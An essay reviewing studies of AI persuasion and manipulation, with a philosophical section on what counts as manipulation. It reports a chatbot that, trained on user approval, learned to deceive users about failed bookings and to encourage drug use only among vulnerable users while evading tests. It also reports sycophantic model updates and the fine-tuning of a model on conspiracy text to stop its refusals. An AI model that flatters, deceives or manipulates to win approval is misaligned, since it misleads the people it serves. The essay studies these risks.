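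The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

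In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in average final agreement from this group. If the average was 50 in the control group and 58 among people who had talked to a debater, the debaters' effect would be eight percentage points.

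The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. The table shows how the human groups prepared and performed.

| Human persuaders | Number | Basic pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
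| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour | About 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice, in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

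The tournament winners came from a separate four-round contest in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. Using several rounds helps to separate ability from luck. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues by voting for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

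Persuasive skill varies among people. The tournament winners had about one and a half times the effect of the random laypeople, and the coached debaters had about twice. But even the coached debaters had only about 70% of the effect of the AI models, which moved people by around 13 points.

The coaching took place over two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their effect on opinions rose by about one point, which could be chance. In a separate analysis that compared the debaters with the AI conversations from the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

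A group's average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters had separate estimates from before and after coaching. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

A random layperson had only about eight conversations, so one or two easily persuaded partners could make that person look exceptionally persuasive. To correct for this, the researchers pulled each estimate towards the average for the person's group. Because this would also understate the ability of anyone who really was exceptional, they repeated the analysis without the adjustment. Three estimates were then significantly higher than the AI's, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone. The experiments therefore provide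 no good evidence that any of these persuaders could beat the AI, though the estimate for any one person is imprecise.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

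The results also count against Marcus's suggestion that language models only parrot the right bits of text. These conversations typically lasted six exchanges, long enough that people could raise objections that no stored text answers, and the AI did better than people who answer objections in competitions.

### Raising real money

The fourth experiment asked people for money, because moving a slider on a survey costs them nothing. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers chose this charity because the firm's canvassers were best prepared to raise money for it. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

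Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave larger amounts. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

The AI had one advantage that did not come from training on human text. The researchers told it to describe what individual donations achieve, because an earlier experiment had found that this worked. The canvassers may also have been less comfortable typing to strangers than talking to them. Participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received, which is much easier than handing over savings, so this experiment doesn't show how well AI would do at obtaining large sums.

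### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In the first experiment, the elite debaters averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message. The AI averaged 294 words per message and began replying in less than a second. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' length and pace. It averaged 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before replying.

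The slowed AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the AI that could write freely. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or slow version, the restrictions must have caused the drop, but the experiment can't separate the effect of shorter messages from that of longer waits.

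The slowed AI wasn't perfectly matched to the coached debaters. Its conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges on average, while theirs lasted 4.7. The AI therefore wrote roughly a quarter more words per conversation, even though its messages were no longer than the debaters'. The platform may also have slowed the humans down, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

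Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI is more persuasive because it packs more information into a conversation. They used an automated system to count fact-checkable claims, such as a statement about how much a policy costs. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero.

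People's ratings of their conversation partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

The claims explanation still rests on correlations, because nobody varied the number of claims alone. It also seems incomplete, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and only tied with them. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. If every doubling of the number of claims added as much as the step from 12 to 37 claims seems to have done, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.5 points. They must have been doing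 something else well, or each of their claims counted for more.

It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. This could explain why extra claims helped here when the clearly weak arguments in *The paradox of argument strength* did not. Someone chatting about British policy may be unable to tell which of 37 claims are weak.

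Accuracy made little difference to how persuasive the claims were. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People also hardly noticed inaccuracy, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An AI could therefore persuade people with many true claims or many false ones, and which it uses matters a great deal for whether its success counts as manipulation.

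Liu and colleagues' explanation, that the AI sounds more certain, did not hold in these experiments. The AI models used fewer words like "completely" than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce the models' lead.

### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero and 1.5 points below the AI's.

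The AI's advantage lasted, but most of its effect faded. About a seventh of the change it originally produced remained, compared with about a twentieth for human persuaders, although the second figure is very uncertain because so little was left to measure. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the earlier talk with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

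The small effect that remained months later helps address the worry that people in these experiments move the slider to please the researchers or because they have stopped paying attention. Neither would explain an effect that lasted that long. Unlike the original experiments, however, the follow-up was not preregistered.

How much the decay in persuasive effect matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that talks to a voter in January needs the effect to last until the election, and most of it probably won't. A fraudster who gets a bank transfer during the conversation needs it to last only until the money is sent. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, although many people now talk to a chatbot every day.

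### The persuaders nobody tested

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited. The most important missing group for Hinton's argument is professional manipulators, such as confidence tricksters. Getting individuals to act against their own interests may be quite a different skill from winning arguments in front of judges, which is what debaters train to do. Researchers would have trouble recruiting expert swindlers for a study.

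All the conversations took place in writing, which suits a language model. People might close the gap, or fall further behind, if they could use their voice and face. One earlier study found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, which gives some reason to doubt that this would change the result much.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were talking to. Much real influence comes from friends, relatives and doctors, whom people have particular reason to trust, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. The experiments also don't cover a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year and that is no longer quite a stranger.

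Finally, the people being persuaded had volunteered for paid online studies and were willing to discuss policy for 15 minutes. Outside a study, most people can end the conversation. The AI's lead held in nearly all the groups of participants that the researchers examined, but people who would never agree to such a conversation might react differently, and a persuader might not get them to talk at all.

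### A better persuader or a faster one

The first part of premise 3 is now well supported for written conversation, where today's chatbots can be more persuasive than the average person. Even the slowed AI had about twice the effect of random laypeople. Hinton's estimate on *StarTalk* that AI was "almost as good as a person" was therefore too low, at least for persuasion in text.

Whether AI is more persuasive than the best humans is harder to judge. The AI beat every group of experts when it could write as it liked, but only matched the best of them when it had to write at their speed and length. This difference matters little to the person being persuaded, since scammers won't make a chatbot wait 92 seconds before replying, but it matters for explaining where the AI's advantage comes from.

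The debaters had to write far faster than people wrote much of a model's training text. Somebody might take a week to write a campaign briefing with 37 well-chosen facts, while a model can produce something similar between two messages in a chat. The model could then beat any debater typing live without writing better than the people it learned from. The proof that a faithful copy can't outdo its best source compares how well letters succeed, regardless of how long each took to write. So these results don't show that a model can outdo its best source by imitation alone.

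One way to investigate this would be to give the human experts more time. A team of debaters could spend a week preparing long, factual answers to every likely objection, then paste them into the conversation. If they matched the unrestricted AI, its advantage would seem to be mostly speed. If they still lost, it would be more plausible that the AI has some persuasive skill that the experts lack.

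Even that experiment couldn't show that the AI learned its skill from human text, because all the models in these contests had gone through post-training as well as pretraining. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the researchers also instructed the models to use a strategy that had been found by testing it on people.

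## Which part of training makes models persuasive

Hinton attributes models' persuasiveness to next-word prediction, but post-training and the researchers' instructions may also have contributed. Measuring the effect of each requires changing it while keeping the others fixed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was the largest attempt to do this. In the study, 76,977 participants in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. They rated their agreement before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. Some of the same researchers later used before-and-after ratings in the contests with debaters.

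The table shows how many points each change added to a model's effect. It also shows the change in the percentage of the model's factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate. "Open" models are ones whose connection strengths anyone can download.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in pretraining, with the same post-training | +1.8 | Higher |
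| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training open models on the most persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The same, companies' finished models | +0.6 | – |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 | – |

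### What a larger model adds

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation that went into pretraining it, which is roughly

6 × (number of connection strengths) × (number of training tokens)

The smallest model had half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The largest open model, a version of Llama 3, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 5,000 times as much computation.

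The researchers gave most of the open models the same post-training, on 100,000 example conversations, so differences between these models should come mainly from pretraining. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points, which comes to almost seven points over the 3.7 tenfold increases between the smallest model and the largest. No other change in the table made as large a difference, and this trend is the study's best evidence for Hinton's view.

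This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because a larger model may also learn more from the same 100,000 conversations or be better at following an instruction to persuade. ChatGPT also wrote those conversations, so even the lightly trained models were partly imitating a finished chatbot.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found that larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March 2025 version, shifted opinions by 8.6 points. OpenAI's changes to post-training therefore seem to have increased persuasiveness by about as much as the general trend would predict from more than 100 times the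 computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training and prompting will do more than model size to make AI more persuasive in the near future. Their conclusion is about future gains, so pretraining may still have supplied most of the persuasiveness that models already have.

### What instructions add

For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: arguing from the listener's own moral values, as Feinberg and Willer recommended, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader spends a long time drawing out the other person's views before arguing.

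An instruction doesn't change a model's connection strengths, so the models must already have been able to argue more effectively, but they did so less unless asked. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

Personal information helped much less, with no method adding more than a point. The researchers gave models a person's initial rating and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also their age, politics and other details. On political issues, at least, the content of a model's argument seems to matter far more than information about the listener, although Hinton put a lot of weight on the persuader seeing someone's Facebook page.

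The instruction to use facts also made models less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis picked out as likely to be the most persuasive, the models made an average of 22 claims per conversation. About 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

False claims don't appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it became no more persuasive. The models may have made false claims because they ran out of true ones, as a model might when asked for a twentieth fact about rail fares.

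### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The reward model in this study is a program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. To build it, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind and the person had rated their agreement afterwards. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how it would turn out. In use, the system works like this:

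1. The person sends a message.
2. The persuading model drafts 12 replies, each drawn at random from its own probabilities. (In the last experiment it drafted 20.)
3. The reward model reads the conversation with each draft added and predicts how far the person's opinion will move.
4. The program sends the draft with the highest prediction and throws the others away. It does the same at every later turn.

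Suppose the persuading model writes an excellent reply 10% of the time. If it writes 12 drafts and a perfect judge picks the best one, the system sends an excellent reply about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²).

The program now chooses replies using ratings collected from tens of thousands of people to measure which replies work, rather than by how often people write them. This goes beyond imitation, so the argument that a faithful copy can't beat its best source doesn't apply.

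The method made a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, about 50% more persuasive, raising its effect from roughly 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' finished models gained much less, perhaps because their 12 drafts tend to be similar, so choosing the best one makes little difference.

By choosing among drafts, the reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but it added an average of only 1.15 claims to their conversations. Comparing the different instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim went with a gain of 0.3 points, so the added claims would account for only about 0.35 points. The rest of the gain must have come from something else about the replies, such as better-chosen facts.

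### Why copying the winners added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. Although this trained the models to imitate only successes, it added just 0.3 points, which could be chance.

Suppose a model uses two arguments equally often, and one persuades 12% of people while the other persuades 10%. If we keep only the successful conversations, the better argument appears in 12 out of every 22, or about 55%. A model that copies these conversations will use the better argument about 55% of the time and persuade 11.1% of people, up from 11%. A judge that can tell which argument is better would pick it every time, which would persuade 12%. When techniques differ only slightly, many successes depend on the listener, so copying successes does little to favor the better technique.

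*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* appears to have found the opposite. In this much smaller study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The researchers started with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already been altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they fine-tuned it on pages from conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a collection Anthropic had published.

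The conspiracy-trained model moved readers by 0.103 on the study's scale. After the training on arguments, it moved them by 0.178, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. Finally, the researchers trained it to prefer whichever of two arguments for the same claim had moved people more. The effect was then 0.185, with no detectable improvement. GPT-4's texts moved readers by 0.055, about the same as a neutral text (0.056).

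In this study, imitation helped and learning from outcomes didn't. But the two studies started from very different models. Hackenburg and colleagues' open models could already hold a conversation and argue a case, whereas this one had just been trained to continue conspiracy blogs. Imitation can certainly help a poor persuader become an ordinary one, but the model may have learned from the arguments what kind of text to write as much as how to persuade.

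The result for the last stage is also only weak evidence that training on outcomes is useless. The pairs came from the same collection the model had already been through ten times, so they contained little new information. And judging by how much readers' responses varied, the true gain could be as large as 0.06, which is most of what the previous stage added.

The study has other problems. The researchers didn't preregister it, and some of their statistical assumptions turned out to be false. Readers saw a fixed text and couldn't argue back. The "neutral" text was a single sentence stating the position, such as that the penny should stay in circulation, so it wasn't entirely neutral. GPT-4 is also a very old model now, so its failure here is weak evidence about current models.

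The paper also cites the *Science* study, which it wrongly credits to Lin and colleagues, to support fine-tuning on persuasive examples. In that study, this method had almost no effect.

### Learning from likes and clicks

Companies have much larger records of which messages work than researchers do. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected 1.57 million pairs of tweets from company accounts. The tweets in each pair came from the same account within 45 days of each other and meant nearly the same thing, but one got many more likes.

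GPT-4 picked the more popular tweet about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was right up to 62% of the time when it was first shown ten examples. A model with 13 billion parameters initially did no better than guessing. After Singh and colleagues trained it on this kind of data, it was right 77–81% of the time, with 77% for companies whose tweets it had never seen.

This is compatible with GPT-4's success at predicting social science experiments, because many of those experiments compared messages with different content, or a message with no message at all. The tweets in a pair have much the same content but different wording, and models seem to have learned very little about the effects of wording from ordinary training. An advertiser who has already decided on the content and wants help with the wording would do better with the small model.

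Likes are a poor measure of persuasion because people mostly like what they already agree with. Many of the pairs also had different pictures, which were described to the models only in captions. Singh and colleagues also had their model rewrite unpopular tweets. It scored better than GPT-4, but the scores came from another model trained on the same kind of data, and nobody posted the rewritten tweets to see how people responded.

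Meta ran that sort of test on advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the model behind a Meta tool that suggests new wordings for advertisers' ads. One had learned to imitate example rewrites, some by contractors and others by a larger model. The other, AdLlama, had further training based on clicks.

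For this, the researchers first trained a reward model on past ads that were identical except for their text, so that it learned which wording got more clicks. AdLlama then wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted AdLlama's connection strengths to raise

(predicted success) − *β* × (distance from the original model) − *α* × (length)

The second term stops the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model scores too highly, and the third stops it from writing longer and longer ads. The constants *α* and *β* set the weight of these penalties. Unlike picking the best of 12 drafts, this method changes the model itself, so its first draft is already likely to score well.

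Over ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two versions. Those with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of ad views, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative gain of 6.7% (plausible range about 1% to 13%).

This is a real effect on customers, and it came from adding click data to the training of a model that could already imitate ads. But the advertisers with AdLlama also used 18.5% more variations of their ads, and Facebook tends to show whichever variation is doing best, so some of the gain may come from giving Facebook more ads to choose from. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test a model trained to imitate only the ads with the most clicks, which would have separated the value of the click data from the value of the training method.

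### When the reward is the user's approval

Chatbot companies can reward a model whenever a user gives its answer a thumbs up. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn from this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their chatbot talked to users played by other language models, and training made the answers those users approved of more likely. The researchers repeated this until approval stopped rising.

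The chatbot learned to tell users who wanted to take drugs that they should go ahead. It also learned to say that a flight booking had gone through when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error. Yet it started out as a safety-trained model that almost never did either.

Most users wouldn't reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues next made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to stop lying about the error and instead try to talk users out of travelling.

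Models can also learn to mislead real people, though simulated users may be easier to exploit. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update flattered users in general instead of singling out vulnerable ones, but the cause was similar.

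None of this required Machiavelli, or at least not directly. The reward paid for approval, and the chatbot found manipulative ways of getting it.

### What pretraining has to supply

A reward can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. If a program picks the best of 12 drafts, it can choose a given reply at most 12 times as often as the model would write it in a single draft. A reply the model writes once in a million attempts would still be chosen at most 12 times in a million.

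Several rounds of training can make a tactic far more common than one round can. If each round made a tactic 12 times as common, five rounds would take it from one in a million conversations to about one in four. But the tactic has to appear in the first round, and a one-in-a-million tactic has only a 1% chance of appearing even once in 10,000 conversations. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments found its tactics within a few rounds by random sampling alone, so they can't have been that rare to begin with. Training can also build up a tactic in stages, from a slightly evasive answer to a lie, if each stage earns more approval than the one before.

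Pretraining supplies the language, the facts that make up a persuasive case, and a very wide range of ways to talk to people, including bad ones. A model trained on no human writing would produce random characters, and rewarding it for approval would not teach it to lie about a flight. Pretraining also supplies most of the reward model's knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was a copy of GPT-4o, and 56,283 conversations would be far too few to teach a program both English and persuasion.

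Hinton is therefore right that next-word prediction is necessary, and the effect of size suggests it contributes a lot. But most of these methods also use information about what worked on people, which human writing mostly lacks.

### An experiment that could separate them

None of these studies tested a model that had only been pretrained. Even the plainest models had also been trained on example conversations. This is understandable, since a model that has only been pretrained can't be relied on to hold a conversation. But a researcher could still test one by giving it the start of a transcript in which a skilled campaigner talks to a stranger, letting it write the campaigner's next line, and stopping it when it starts writing the stranger's.

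The test would then compare this model with its post-trained version on the same issues. Both would have to write messages of the same length at the same speed, so that the post-trained version couldn't win simply by writing more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI limited to human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. Ideally, the pretraining text would date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so that the model couldn't have learned to argue from chatbot output.

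The study would need roughly 1,600 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference, assuming people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of about 20 points.

If the pretrained model did about as well as its post-trained version, Hinton would be right that the skill comes from pretraining. If it did much worse, the researchers could have it draft 12 replies at each turn and have a reward model pick the most persuasive. If that closed the gap, the pretrained model could already write persuasive replies but rarely did. If it still did worse with 100 drafts, and the reward model was good at recognizing persuasive replies, then post-training had probably taught the model something about persuasion that it hadn't learned from predicting human text.

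## Whether persuasive skill is skill at manipulation

A doctor who talks a nervous patient into an operation she needs and a swindler who talks her out of her savings both persuade her, but only the swindler manipulates her. The contests with debaters and fundraisers did not settle premise 4, that a model learns manipulation and not only persuasion. Testing it requires a definition of manipulation and experiments in which models try to mislead people or steer them without their knowledge.

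### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons and evidence to assess, and with coercion, which uses force or serious threats. They don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main approaches, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

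A strict reading of "bypassing" reason leaves out most everyday manipulation. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as well as people imagine, but someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. That covers a con artist's misdirection but not a teenager's nagging for a new phone, since the parent knows what is going on. Widening the definition to any influence that isn't rational would go too far, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

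On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt, exaggerated fear, or attention to the wrong thing. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is then one form of manipulation. Nagging is a problem for this account too, since a parent who buys the phone to get some peace hasn't made any mistake. *Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that the account covers many standard cases, but argues that it "fails where it matters most".

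On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that nobody could reasonably refuse, which would be coercion. A patient might take a drug to avoid upsetting her doctor, not because she thinks it will help. The account fits nagging well, but it doesn't explain how a con artist can manipulate people by being pleasant company.

Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers examples of both but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. It is still probably the most useful definition for judging AI, because researchers can check whether a conversation left someone with a false belief or a misplaced fear, or wore them down until they agreed.

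### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot gives someone thirty true facts in favour of a rail policy, faster than anyone could weigh them. The AI did something like this in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, with some false claims mixed in. If the listener changes her mind because one of the facts matters to her, the chatbot has persuaded her rationally. If she changes her mind because she assumes any case with thirty facts must be strong, a persuader who counted on that has tricked her. The choice of facts matters too, because thirty true facts from one side can give a false picture. The contests didn't show which of these explains the AI's success, so we can't tell from them how much of it was manipulation.

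Sincere flattery is harder to classify. If a colleague tells you that your report was excellent, and means it, just before asking you to cover her weekend shift, she hasn't given you a false belief about the report. But its quality is no reason to take the shift, and she may have mentioned it only because praise makes people agreeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists charm among the tactics that the trickery account struggles with. Robert Noggle, who developed one version of that account, could answer that she has drawn your attention to something irrelevant to the decision. It isn't clear what sincerity would be for a chatbot. If it had learned to praise every report, its praise would sometimes be correct by luck.

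A charity's fundraiser might point out that you spent more on coffee this week than a mosquito net costs. If you really ought to give, the guilt you feel is deserved, and on the trickery account nothing is wrong with the appeal. On the pressure account, it might still be objectionable if you pay mainly to end an uncomfortable conversation. The charity's good work could justify the pressure, but the pressure wouldn't be a reason to give.

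Finally, suppose a persuader gives a wrong figure for the average rail fare while making another point. If she believes the figure, she has made an honest mistake, but if she knows it is wrong, she is trying to deceive, even if it makes no difference to the listener. Philosophers disagree about whether the honest mistake is manipulation, because some judge by what the persuader believes and others by whether the resulting belief is faulty. Language models often fall between the two cases, producing a figure because it fits the argument, whether or not it is true.

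### Whether a manipulator needs intentions

*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses Noggle's definition, which requires a manipulator to influence people intentionally. If language models have no intentions, they can't manipulate anyone under this definition, however badly they mislead people.

The intention to manipulate often comes from a person. When a company tells its chatbot to push a product without letting customers notice, the company is manipulating them, and the chatbot is its instrument. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval is a harder case, because it learned to lie about flight bookings without anyone telling it to.

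We could attribute intentions to a model based on its behaviour. If it pursues a goal and changes its story whenever somebody objects, assuming that it intends to mislead people is a good way to predict what it will do next. Or we could use a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. The philosopher Michael Klenk subtitled his 2022 paper on online manipulation "Sometimes hidden, always careless". Careless here means indifferent to whether an influence gives people good reasons, which doesn't require a plan. Training on approval is careless in this sense because it strengthens whatever wins approval, whether or not it is informative.

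Hinton's warning doesn't depend on whether an AI system intends anything. An engineer who leaves a dangerous system running because he believed a false story it generated has made the same mistake either way.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India, using the model Gemini 3 Pro, and measured efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much a conversation changes what people believe or do. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.

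In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they rated their preference between two invented food supplements. The researchers then split people into groups at random. About a third read cards arguing mostly for one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other half.

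The table, worked out from the study's counts, shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended up switching.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini did much better than the cards on policy and finance. On health, it beat them only when told to use manipulative tactics. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. People also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which may be due to its safeguards on medical subjects.

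Some people also acted on their new views. In the finance experiments, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version staked a cash bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the policy experiments, 40% signed a petition that matched the AI's goal, compared with 34%, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In the health experiments, the AI did not clearly change how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

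To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. They did this only for the policy conversations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had no such instructions.

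On policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could easily be chance. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views, while those in which Gemini disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

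The instructions did matter elsewhere. On health, the manipulative version got 55% of people to switch, against 41% for the other version. On finance, it was better at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward the position it argued for. But nobody counted the tactics in those conversations, so we don't know whether the tactics caused these differences.

The propensity figures are also rough. The automated judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. It also checked for attempts to make people feel guilty, and its definition didn't distinguish deserved guilt from undeserved guilt, so an honest appeal for a good charity could count as manipulation.

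Results in India differed from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, people in India were more likely to commit money when the topic was health or policy, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read cards, so they don't show that AI manipulates people more easily in one country than another.

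Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. For example, people can ask questions in a conversation, which they can't do when reading a card. The study shows that Gemini can persuade people and use manipulative tactics, but it gives much weaker evidence that the tactics cause the persuasion.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

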